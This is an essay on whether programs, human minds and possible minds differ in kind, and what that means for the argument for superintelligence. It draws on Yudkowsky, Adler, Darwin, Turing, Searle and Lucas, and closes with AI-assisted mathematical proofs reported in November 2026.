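# Programs, Human Minds and Minds-in-General: The Claim of a Difference in Kind in the Argument for Superintelligence

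## The claim and where it comes from

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. According to the argument for superintelligence, once people can build a machine about as capable as themselves, far more capable machines will follow, perhaps within years. Critics often base their objections on experience with computer programs and people. Some advocates reply that this experience is no guide, because ordinary programs (software whose programmers wrote out its behaviour step by step), human minds and the general class of possible minds differ in kind. By this they mean that the groups differ in more than degree, and by enough that findings about one do not carry over to another.

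In the simplest version of the dispute, a sceptic argues that no machine will ever far outthink us, because people cannot rewrite their own brains and programs only do what programmers tell them to do. An advocate answers that such a machine would be neither a person nor an ordinary program.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski illustrated the half of the claim about brains in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words. He said he cannot point to the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, and Cegłowski thought artificial intelligence might well be too.

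If the advocate is right, the sceptic loses some evidence, but the advocate still needs further reasons to show that superintelligence is likely. Philosophers call this kind of objection undercutting. It removes the support that evidence gives a conclusion, without giving evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, someone who learns that a thermometer is broken should stop trusting its reading of 20 degrees, but has not learned that the room is cold.

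### The argument for superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965, in a passage that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

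Good's reasoning starts from a machine that already far surpasses every human. Vinge covered the step from a human-level machine to that one in a single sentence, saying that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt that beings more intelligent can be constructed shortly thereafter". He relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also saw that speed alone might not be enough. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would produce any human insight.

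The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in a review essay also titled *Superintelligence*, found that nearly all of the book's core ideas had appeared earlier, or at the same time, in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Stripped down, the shared argument has four steps:

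1. Thinking minds exist and arise from ordinary physics, so a machine could in principle think.
2. People will sooner or later build a machine about as capable as a human.
3. Nothing holds machines at that level.
4. Machines that can do AI research will improve AI, and the improved machines will do the research better still.

Advocates introduce the claim of a difference in kind at step 3 and use it again at step 4, where sceptics can cite evidence for their doubts. Nobody has met a mind much better than the best human minds, no ordinary program has ever improved itself to the level of genius, and centuries of trying to improve ourselves have left the human brain about the same. Someone who considers this good evidence about AI will doubt that machines will become much more intelligent than us.

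Step 4 also depends on how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself, which nobody has measured well. Yudkowsky later called this the return on cognitive reinvestment, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If the return is low, the process peters out, however different the machine is from a human.

### Three classes of mind, three separate claims

Yudkowsky gave the fullest early statement of the claim in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). Most of the paper is a theory of how intelligence works and how one might build it. In Part III, he assumes that somebody has built a seed AI, his term for an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself, and considers what happens next.

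Part III opens with the difference between evolution and deliberate design, which leads Yudkowsky to the idea of seed AI. He then compares humans, who are flexible and generally intelligent, with existing computer programs, which never get bored and can run through long sequences of simple steps very fast. He warns that the advantages of programs might not carry over to real AI, which is "not a computer program any more than a human is a cell". He then turns to a third class, minds-in-general, which includes all possible minds and of which human minds are a small part. He lists advantages that such minds might have over ours, including a built-in sense for reading code and the ability to absorb new hardware.

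The wider class was useful because AI had a poor record in 2002, and predicting the strengths of machines that nobody could build looked presumptuous. Yudkowsky invited readers who felt this to treat the list as a comparison between humans and possible minds, and to judge separately whether any actual project could produce one. That is a fair way to divide the question, though it postpones the harder part.

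The overall claim has three parts, which can stand or fall separately.

*Programs do not represent AI.* An AI would run on code much as a person runs on cells. What matters about a person is the way the cells are organised, and a biologist who knows everything about amoebas knows little about people. Yudkowsky held that the same goes for inferences from code to a mind made of code. This is the reply to the sceptic's remark that programs only do what programmers tell them to do. (His own target was the opposite mistake, crediting AI with the virtues of a calculator.)

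*Humans do not represent minds-in-general.* Evolution shaped the human brain for the lives of hunter-gatherers, and built it from neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second. Yudkowsky called humans a "noncentral special case", and thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if the limits on intelligence in general were at our level. He also admitted that he had no theory of minds-in-general, because even two examples would be too few to draw a curve through, and so far there is only one. One example is not enough to show that other minds share our limits, or how far they would exceed them.

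*Human progress does not represent self-improvement.* Yudkowsky distinguished what does the improving from what is improved. In human culture, the brain does the improving and has stayed roughly constant for some fifty thousand years, while knowledge grows faster as it accumulates because it helps people find more. He called this weak self-improvement, and put the evolution of our ancestors in the same category because natural selection, which did the improving, also stayed constant. In strong self-improvement, the changes also raise the intelligence that makes them. For example, a seed AI that found a better way to reason would use it to look for the next one.

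Yudkowsky wrote that the exponential growth of human knowledge sets no minimum speed for the early stages of self-improvement, when the AI is weak and its programmers do most of the work, and no maximum speed for the later ones. He did not conclude that strong self-improvement must be fast. People who cite the paper as a prediction of certain runaway growth tend to leave out that the early stages could be slow.

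Someone can accept one part of the claim and reject another. For instance, they can believe that today's AI systems are nothing like ordinary programs, but that any mind will still have to learn about the world through slow experiments, much as people do.

### How programs, trained models and brains get their abilities

The sceptic's two remarks are about where abilities come from and who can change them, so it helps to have the mechanics in view.

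An ordinary program has its abilities because somebody wrote them down. A programmer who wants software to calculate income tax writes out the rates, the thresholds and the order of the steps. If the answer is wrong, someone can find the faulty line and change it. Such a program can still outdo its makers. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using a search procedure written by programmers who could not have beaten him themselves.

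A trained model, such as a language model, gets its abilities differently. Developers write code for a large network of simple arithmetic operations. The network contains adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random, so at first it produces rubbish. A training procedure then supplies an example (for a language model, a stretch of text with the next word hidden), measures how wrong the network's guess is, and calculates for each weight which direction of change would reduce the error. It adjusts every weight a little:

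new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

The procedure, called gradient descent, repeats this over vast amounts of data. Developers usually follow it with further training that rewards good answers. The result is billions of numbers that together produce working software or a passable sonnet. Ordinary code still carries out the arithmetic, so the sceptic is right that a program is running, but nobody wrote a rule for sonnets or chose the numbers by hand. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of these methods, said that people had designed only the learning algorithm, and that this was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case on AI, quotes the remark from a television interview.

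A trained model can learn without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and no records of human play, and after three days it was better than any human player.

A human brain owes its abilities to natural selection and experience. Natural selection shaped the genome without foresight, by keeping whatever worked. The genome, about 750 megabytes by Yudkowsky's figure, guides the growth of a brain with around a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections. Experience then alters those connections throughout life. A person can study and practise, but cannot look up the strength of a connection and set it to a better value. People also cannot copy a skill directly into another brain, so they have to pass it on through speech, writing or example.

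Trained models fall between ordinary programs and human minds. Developers can copy a model's weights in full and alter any number in them, which nobody can do with a brain, but they mostly don't know which numbers to alter. *AI is not software* points out that they instead change a model's behaviour by training it further or changing its instructions. Cegłowski made the same observation in support of the sceptics, arguing that trained networks are opaque and that, short of retraining them on more data, there is no obvious place to tweak them to make them better. The advocate's claim that "it is not an ordinary program" is therefore true of these systems, but it does not settle whether they could usefully rewrite themselves.

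### The 2002 paper and the 2025 book

Yudkowsky announced a draft of the paper by email on 21 April 2002, as a chapter for a collection that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, was published in 2007. The paper therefore predates the rise of deep learning, the training of large networks that produced today's language models, and its view of AI reflects that. Yudkowsky grouped neural networks with search trees and other stand-alone tools, which he did not consider substitutes for intelligence. He blamed AI's failures on the search for a single simple principle, and expected success to come from a carefully planned system of many interdependent parts.

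That expectation has held up badly. In 2016 Cegłowski said that AI was succeeding by training relatively simple networks on huge amounts of data, and today's leading models come from the same approach at far greater scale. This does not refute Part III as a whole, because Yudkowsky deliberately kept his claims about possible minds separate from his views on how to build one. But some of the advantages he foresaw, especially those that rest on an AI's understanding of its own code, were advantages of a designed machine.

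Yudkowsky was also hopeful in the paper. He wrote that he was pursuing AI to reach minds beyond the human level, because he believed that "human civilization will benefit greatly from breaching the upper bounds on intelligence". Goertzel, who knew him at the time, remembers him as more excited than frightened, and as hoping to work out how to make such a machine reliably friendly before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

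In a 2008 blog post, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought the paper was about AI when it was really about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. Emil Gilliam, who read a draft, had suggested that his picture of AI was too close to the human one. Yudkowsky had replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers to understand and therefore to build. By 2008 he regarded this reply as an excuse, like supposing that a flying machine needs feathers because one does not understand flight. He did not retract the claim that humans are a poor sample of possible minds, but criticized himself for not taking it seriously enough. That same year he drew all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds.

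Yudkowsky became less hopeful. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. Jakub Kraus (2025) recalls the post in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in 2025. The book's thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

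The book still claims that an AI differs from a program, but it gives a new reason. Its second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted", and in the online *Resources for Chapter 2* Yudkowsky and Soares explain that AIs are code running on computers and yet unlike traditional handcrafted software. The reason given in 2002 was that an AI's designers would have built something far more intricately organised than a program, whereas the reason given in 2025 is that nobody designed the AI's inner workings.

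The new reason fits existing systems much better than the old one did, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim about self-improvement. MIRI still maintains that AIs can modify themselves "far more rapidly and fundamentally than humans can", since much of their architecture is digital. It also maintains that engineers cannot tell why a modern AI makes a given choice. Both statements may be true. But the seed AI of 2002 was supposed to improve itself by understanding its own design. An AI that understands its weights no better than its engineers do would have to improve itself as they do now, by running experiments and training a successor.

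## What it means for minds to differ in kind

A language model runs on ordinary code, but it gets its abilities in a way that resembles neither a tax program nor a brain. Whether that makes it a different kind of thing depends on what "kind" means. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler gave useful definitions in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), his book on the older dispute about whether people differ in kind from other animals.

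### Degree, threshold and kind

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. Adler's example in *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020) is two airport runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough, and finding more makes us surer that the difference is real but does not make it greater. Things that differ in kind can still differ only in degree in other ways, so a long list of similarities between people and apes does not show that they are of one kind.

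In *The continuity of nature*, a public lecture, Adler (1966) said that intermediates are always possible between things that differ in degree and never between things that differ in kind. For example, someone can always build a runway with a length between those of two others, but no figure is halfway between having angles and having none. Checking for possible intermediates also exposes differences in kind that are only apparent. If you black out some bands of a rainbow, the remaining colours look like separate kinds only because the shades between them are hidden.

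Adler called a genuine difference in kind superficial if it is explained by a difference in degree that crosses a threshold. As ice warms, for example, its molecules move gradually faster until it melts and you can no longer walk on it. A radical difference in kind has no such explanation. Adler admitted that he had no safe example of one from the rest of nature, because he expected somebody to find an underlying difference in degree. He thought human conceptual thought was probably the exception. He reasoned that the concept of a triangle covers every triangle, while every material thing is one particular thing, so a brain alone could not account for concepts. Judith Economos (1968), in the RAND Corporation paper *Identity and "The Difference"*, replied that a brain could think of something universal by means of particular brain states, much as we utter a word by making a particular noise.

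The claim about AI does not require a radical difference in kind. Its advocates hold that minds arise from ordinary physics, so they expect every difference between a brain, a language model and a calculator to be a difference in the amount and arrangement of matter. Such differences are superficial in Adler's sense, but they can still be enormous (steam can drive a locomotive, and ice can't). The fact that people and AIs are both "just physics" is therefore no objection to the claim.

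Adler also proposed a test of the view that human thought needs something immaterial. In *The difference it makes* (1966), the last lecture of his series, he said that a machine able to converse in an ordinary language such as English would decisively refute this view and show that people differ from animals only superficially. Language models now hold such conversations, so by his test the view is refuted.

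Economos also found the definitions too broad, which matters more here. Under them, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. They also make every object radically different from every other, because no two objects can occupy exactly the same place at the same time. She thought one could probably fix this by restricting which properties count. Until somebody specifies the property, "AI differs in kind from us" is true but tells us almost nothing.

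### Darwin and the baboons

Charles Darwin granted in 1871 that people are far ahead of apes and other advanced animals in mental power, but called the difference "one of degree and not of kind". He thought that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a person, and that countless gradations filled even the wider gap. Adler reads Darwin as believing that species look like separate kinds only because the forms between them have died out.

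In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They reviewed experiments on many species and concluded that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Even a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. According to Penn and colleagues, no other animal has shown this ability, not even those that pass laboratory tests of "same" and "different".

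One experiment they discuss shows why passing such a test may not be enough. Joël Fagot and colleagues showed two baboons and two people a sample of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and rewarded them for choosing another display with the same pattern. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons matched, but fell to chance when they differed. We would expect this if the baboons had been judging how much variety a display contained, since two different icons are only slightly more varied than two identical ones. Most people instead treat "same" and "different" as a yes-or-no matter. The experiment tested only two baboons, but Penn and colleagues base their argument on the pattern across many such studies.

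Yet they describe their disagreement with Darwin as "hedged", and say in a note that all differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree. They use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap between what human minds and other living minds can do, and they accept that evolution crossed it in small steps. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a commentary published with the paper, attributed the apparent gap to the extinction of all our close relatives and called it premature to trace everything to one trait. These are real disagreements about animal minds, but much of the dispute over "degree" and "kind" disappears once we separate how a difference arose from what it is now. For example, a prediction of how baboons would manage with two icons would be wrong if it were based on how people do, whichever word we used for the difference.

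Darwin's phrase has another drawback. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, an introduction to a 2025 collection of research on animal cognition, criticises him for measuring animal minds by their similarity to ours, when evolution has taken them along many separate paths. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman had already offered an alternative to the single scale in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), where he proposed that we stop looking for one line between things with minds and things without. According to Yampolskiy's summary in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman thought the space of minds contained many discontinuities, so it was neither a continuum nor a division in two. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, and then explain those abilities by the software-like designs that produce them.

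If Sloman is right, we should not expect a single answer to whether an AI differs in kind from a person. A language model can discuss grammar, which groups it with people and separates it from baboons. But anyone with the model's file can copy it exactly, which separates it from both people and baboons.

### A cell, a kettle and an aircraft

Yudkowsky compared the relation between a program and an AI to that between a cell and a human. A person can speak and a single cell can't, so they differ in kind in that respect. The difference is superficial, since every speaker grew gradually from a single cell. But cyanide kills people by stopping their cells from using oxygen, so we can learn a great deal about poisons by studying cells, though almost nothing about conversation.

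Adler's standard example is water and steam. Water stays in a cup and steam fills the kitchen, yet both are made of the same molecules, and a kilogram of water boils into a kilogram of steam. The boundary between them looks sharp in a kettle, but above about 374 °C and 218 times normal air pressure, water has no boiling point. By passing through those conditions, water can go from liquid to vapour without ever boiling. Whether there are intermediates between water and steam therefore depends on the temperature and pressure.

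Birds fly by flapping their wings, while airliners have fixed wings and jet engines. A bird's muscle power limits how fast it can fly under its own effort, but that limit doesn't apply to airliners, which have no muscles. Both still need air flowing over their wings to stay up, and both stall if they tilt their wings too steeply. Someone who had studied only birds would be right about stalling but badly wrong about the top speed of aircraft.

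In each pair, what we learn about one thing carries over to the other when the same cause is at work in both, even if they differ in kind in other ways. What we learn can also fail to carry over between things of the same kind. Mice and horses are both mammals, with bones and blood, but a mouse can walk away from a fall down a mine shaft that would kill a horse, because the horse is so much larger.

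Each part of the claim therefore needs a particular difference to support it. Sceptics who say that a program does only what its programmers told it to do attribute this limit to somebody having written out the behaviour. To answer them, the advocate must show that AI's abilities come from a different source than those of ordinary programs. That difference would not remove limits that come from running on a computer at all, such as finite memory.

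The comparison between humans and minds-in-general is less straightforward, because humans are minds and so cannot differ from the whole class the way a triangle differs from a circle. Yudkowsky also wrote that humans are "not good examples of minds-in-general", which is a better way to put it because it treats humans as an unrepresentative sample. Penguins are similarly poor examples of birds, since they would mislead you about flight but not about feathers. For each human limit, the advocate needs to identify a cause that other minds need not share, such as the size of the skull. A difference in degree may be enough for this, if a machine has much more memory than we do.

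For self-improvement, the relevant difference is whether the thing doing the improving gets better as a result. There may well be cases between a clear yes and a clear no. For example, a student who learns statistics reasons better afterwards with much the same brain.

### From a human limit to a machine

Take any limit on human thinking and call it L. The advocate's reply to a sceptic then runs:

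1. Humans have limit L.
2. AI is of a different kind from humans.
3. So the human case is no evidence about whether AI has L.

As it stands, this does not follow, because AI might differ from humans in a way unrelated to L, just as aircraft differ from birds in ways unrelated to stalling. Advocates could fix this by making the second step more specific and claiming that AI differs from humans in whatever gives humans L. That is a factual claim, which they would have to defend separately for each limit. The conclusion would also follow if they defined a difference in kind as one so large that findings do not carry over, but the second step would then assume what is in dispute.

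Even the repaired argument does not show that AI lacks L. For about two thousand years, people tried and failed to find a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. People also fail to multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads in one second. In 1800 an advocate of thinking machines could have said of both failures that a machine would differ in kind from a person, so the human record proved nothing about machines. Machines now do the multiplication easily. But in 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method of dividing angles exists, for people or for anything else. The advocate's reply applied equally to both failures, so it could not have shown which limit a machine would escape.

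So the reply undercuts the sceptic's argument but doesn't show that there is no limit. A sceptic who still believes in the limit has to find another reason, as Wantzel did by studying the problem instead of the people who had attempted it.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the reply can achieve. The figures are the author's own illustration, not estimates from the literature.

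Suppose you assign a 50% probability to the hypothesis that L applies to all minds. If the hypothesis is true, humans certainly have L. If it is false, humans might still have L for reasons specific to humans, with probability q. You then observe that humans do have L. How confident should you now be that L applies to all minds?

Suppose you are equally unsure about each of 200 limits, 100 of which bind all minds. Humans have all of those 100 and, if q is 0.2, they also have 20 of the others. So 100 of the 120 limits that humans have bind all minds. The sceptic therefore has a good argument, because learning that humans have a limit should raise your confidence that it binds all minds from 50% to 83%.

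If q is 1, humans have all 200 limits, whether or not other minds share them. Finding that humans have a limit then tells you nothing about which hundred it belongs to, and your confidence stays at 50%. With a starting figure of 50%, the general formula is

confidence that L binds all minds = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

| Chance that humans would have L even if it did not bind all minds (q) | Confidence that L binds all minds, after seeing it in humans |
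| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 1 | 50% |

The claim of a difference in kind works by raising q towards 1. An advocate might argue, for instance, that evolution would have left us with L in any case. A sceptic who was 83% confident and accepts this should become less confident, perhaps much less. But because q is a probability and cannot exceed 1, this argument cannot lower the sceptic's confidence below 50%. To lower it further, the advocate needs a different kind of evidence, such as a mind that lacks L, which would reduce it to zero.

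The same pattern holds for starting probabilities other than 50%. Someone who starts at 10% goes up to 36% when q is 0.2 and stays at 10% when q is 1. Someone who starts at 90%, perhaps because they think they have a proof like Wantzel's, can accept everything the advocate says about human brains and remain at 90%. Two people can therefore agree completely that humans are a poor guide to AI and still disagree about superintelligence as much as they did before.

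The fact that there are billions of people doesn't help the sceptic much either. If human brains share a design and that design produces L, then after finding L in one person we should expect it in the others, and checking them adds almost no evidence. A mind with a separate history would be a more useful second case.

Finally, the hypothesis in the example is about all minds, and an AI could have a limit that some other minds don't have. Suppose q is 1, so the chance that L applies to all minds is still 50%. Suppose also that if L doesn't apply to all minds, there is a 40% chance that a particular AI has it anyway. The chance that this AI has L is then 70% (50% plus 40% of the remaining 50%). For a language model, the human case may bear directly on the 40% figure, because a model that learns from human writing can pick up common human mistakes from it, however different its workings are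 from a brain's.

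## Why an AI is said not to be a computer program

Right after listing what programs do better than people, Yudkowsky remarks that a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell. He was warning readers against assuming that AI would have those strengths, but the remark also applies to the weaknesses of software.

### What programs do better than people

In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that the programs of the day had four definite advantages over people. They can repeat a task endlessly without getting bored. They can carry out long, complicated jobs without the mistakes people make when they lose focus or try to hold too much in mind. Their hardware performs long sequences of simple steps far faster than neurons can. People can also reconfigure any part of a program, whereas no intelligent engineer took part in human evolution.

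A mind made of code could lack some of the advantages of an ordinary program. A tax program never gets bored with tax returns because it doesn't compare one task with another. A mind with many possible uses for its time has to notice when a task isn't making progress, which is one function of boredom in humans.

Arithmetic is a clearer case because it happened. In 2022 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed that machine learning seemed unable to learn to add up a long list of numbers or multiply large ones. He quotes the remark in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, his blog with Bill Gasarch. The chips running those networks did billions of multiplications a second without error, but the networks still got the sums wrong. Anyone who expected an AI to be good at arithmetic because computers are would have mistaken the hardware's abilities for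 the network's.

Yudkowsky then argued separately for some of the same advantages. He thought that an AI might do routine thinking orders of magnitude faster than we do, even if it had to "burn" much of its hardware's speed imitating the brain's parallel processing. He suggested that people who could edit their own source code would install "a volume control on 'boredom' at tax time". He also imagined an AI writing small programs and using them inside its own thoughts, as if Kasparov could connect a chess computer to his feel for the board. This is the right approach, since each advantage then has its own reason and doesn't depend on AI being software.

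Taken literally, though, Yudkowsky's sentence is false. In the broad sense a program is anything a computer can run, and a language model is certainly that. What he denied was that an AI would be much like an *ordinary* program, so his point cannot remove a limit that applies to programs in the broad sense. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that there is such a limit: no program can work out correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. His proof covers every AI that runs on a computer, however cleverly somebody has organised it. (It does the sceptic little good, since nobody has shown that people can do this either.)

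The sentence also doesn't particularly help optimists. If advocates use it to dismiss the remark that programs only do what programmers tell them to do, they can't then promise that AI will be as exact as a calculator because it is software.

### Programs that lack something minds have

People distinguished programs from minds long before 2002, usually to argue that machines would never think. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction but classes AI as a mind rather than a program.

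Ada Lovelace made the best-known early remark of this sort in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. The physicist David Deutsch holds a related view, that today's AI is the opposite of general intelligence.

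Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said that machines often took him by surprise, and asked how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not simply grow from what they had been taught. He also thought that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe a machine could do more than it was told to.

Turing's broader reply explained why people think machines cannot, for example, learn from experience or do something really new. People see thousands of machines in their lives, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and with little variety in what they do, and conclude that machines in general must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought that many of the supposed limits came from the very small memories of the machines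 people had seen. Yudkowsky used the same undercutting argument half a century later.

The sceptic's best answer to Turing is that some arguments about programs don't generalise from examples. Whether a sceptic can use this answer depends on which sense of "program" their argument needs.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument against AI depends on the narrow sense of "program". In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skill does not consist in following rules. A chess master sees a promising move without counting through the alternatives, and a driver changes gear without consulting a principle. If nobody can state what such people know, no programmer can write it down. AI did struggle with common sense over the next two decades, much as he had predicted. But his argument concerns knowledge that somebody has to write out, and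 a trained model acquires its skills from data. Dreyfus recognised this, and in the 1992 edition of the second book he was more sympathetic to neural networks, though he doubted that they would generalise as we do without bodies and needs like ours.

The philosopher John Searle meant his argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to cover every program. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he could not read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands no Chinese either.

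The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and still wouldn't understand Chinese. But in either version, the man's ignorance proves little about the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese, yet the speaker does. Searle would say that brains have physical powers that produce understanding, and that a program lacks them because it is only a set of rules for rearranging symbols. That may be true, but the thought experiment doesn't establish it.

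Searle's target was a Yale University program that answered questions about restaurant stories, such as whether a man who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Yudkowsky likewise wrote that a program containing a token labelled "hamburger" knows nothing about hamburgers. He thought a far richer organisation would fix this, whereas Searle thought no organisation of symbols could. Their disagreement hardly matters to the argument about superintelligence, because Searle stipulated that the answers coming out of the room are as good as a native speaker's. His argument therefore sets no limit on what a program can *do*, and a machine that understood nothing, in his sense, could still outthink us in every field.

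The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that machines' performance is limited, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The argument uses a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, which applies to any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a machine could list. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which in effect states that G cannot be proved from those axioms. Because the axioms are consistent, G has no proof from them, so it is true. Lucas concluded that for any machine that reasons from fixed axioms, a person can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove, so minds are not machines. Penrose also proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer could simulate.

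The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already found the gap in this reasoning in 1960. A person can see only that if the axioms are consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the axioms are consistent, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as their own reasoning. Penrose replied that mathematicians hold some results beyond serious doubt, and could recognise a sound procedure for reaching them if shown it. But a brain might run on a procedure too complicated for anyone to recognise. Turing had also pointed out that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once.

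The sceptic is right to answer Turing that Searle and Lucas did not generalise from examples, but each of their arguments has its own difficulty. Lovelace's remark and Dreyfus's argument are about programs whose makers know how the work is done. Trained models let us test whether the stereotypes of software still hold when the makers do not know this.

### Originality and the proofs of November 2026

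In November 2026, computers settled several mathematical questions that every mathematician who tried had failed to settle. This should not have been possible if computers cannot originate anything.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which have no divisors except themselves and 1. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the primes are spread out almost as if each whole number x had a chance of 1 ÷ ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This rule predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, about 130 more than the actual 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root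 of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It concerns two ways of reducing a square grid of numbers to a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have more products, but the only difference is still that the determinant subtracts some and the permanent adds them all.

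That small difference changes how hard the calculation is. A grid of 20 by 20 has about 2.4 quintillion products. For the determinant, a schoolbook method avoids nearly all of them and needs only some thousands of steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication. Anthropic's paper, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that for a grid of n by n the number of operations grows at least as fast as

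2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c greater than zero.

A method counts as efficient if the computation it needs stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. Any such power equals 2^(k × log n) for some fixed k. For every k, (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k × log n, so no efficient method exists.

How much people contributed varied a great deal. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a *Quanta Magazine* article in which Konstantin Kakaes described months of repeated, expert-guided work by Alpöge with Claude. Alpöge chose the line of attack and saw which two ideas to combine. By his own account, he then could not keep up with Claude in areas of number theory he had never mastered.

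For VP ≠ VNP, people did much less. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an internal version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the machine-checkable version, while staff helped improve the presentation. The same week, three computer scientists published a method for finding the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. It is the first whose running time is guaranteed to grow only in proportion to the size of the network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three scientists verified and simplified those ideas.

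Lovelace's machine could do whatever we know how to order it to do. Nobody knew how to order a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew how to prove it. A defender of Lovelace could still say that the models only recombined the human mathematics in their training data, and there is some support for this. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is derived from a known argument about a simpler, related problem. Aaronson notes that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with what he calls "the oldest trick in the book", diagonalisation, which is a way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

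But human mathematicians build on old arguments too, and experts did not find the AI proofs routine. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, considered the work on VP ≠ VNP far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. OpenAI's models had solved 372 open problems in October, including the unique games conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards that conjecture for much of her career. In text messages that her husband, Aaronson (2026), published in *The Mathocalypse*, she said that the proof introduces a completely new code and called it "some alien craziness". We would call that proof original if a person had produced it.

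A narrower form of Lovelace's objection survives. Fortnow still believes that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He repeated on 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that nobody should expect AI to settle it soon. He may be right, but his prediction is about one extremely hard problem that people haven't solved either. Fortnow also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and that he didn't imagine it would be finding the proofs within five years.

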